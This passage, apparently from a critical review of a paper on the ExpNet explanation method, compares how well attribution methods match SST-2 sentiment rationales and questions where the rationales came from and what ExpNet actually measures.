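| Layer-wise relevance propagation | .339 |
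| Last-layer attention | .327 |
| Random selection | .258 |
| Attention rollout | .133 |

ExpNet matched the rationales best, even though it was trained on none from film reviews. With only the weights from the classification token, it scored .397, so the weights in the opposite direction added almost nothing for sentiment. Rollout did much worse than a random selection, which fits its negative correlation with gradient × input in Modarressi and colleagues' study. Rollout may have selected separators or punctuation marks, which annotators rarely mark as evidence.

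Part of ExpNet's lead may come from how the methods selected tokens. The other attribution methods had to choose three, the average length of an SST-2 rationale, while ExpNet could choose any number of tokens with a probability above one half. But ExpNet also scored best on SST-2 at ranking important tokens above unimportant ones, which does not depend on a cut-off, so the selection rule is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

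The paper is inconsistent about where the test rationales came from. The main text says that two people independently annotated the SST-2 test set, but the appendix says that a language model wrote the rationales and two people verified a subset of them, 195 for SST-2. If the appendix is right, the scores partly measure agreement with a language model's judgement of which words matter.

Mihaila regards agreement with human rationales as a more principled standard than deletion tests for high-stakes uses, because deletion produces unnatural text. But ExpNet is trained to predict the words people would mark, whether or not the classifier used them. It also doesn't receive the classifier's output, so its highlights don't depend on the predicted class.
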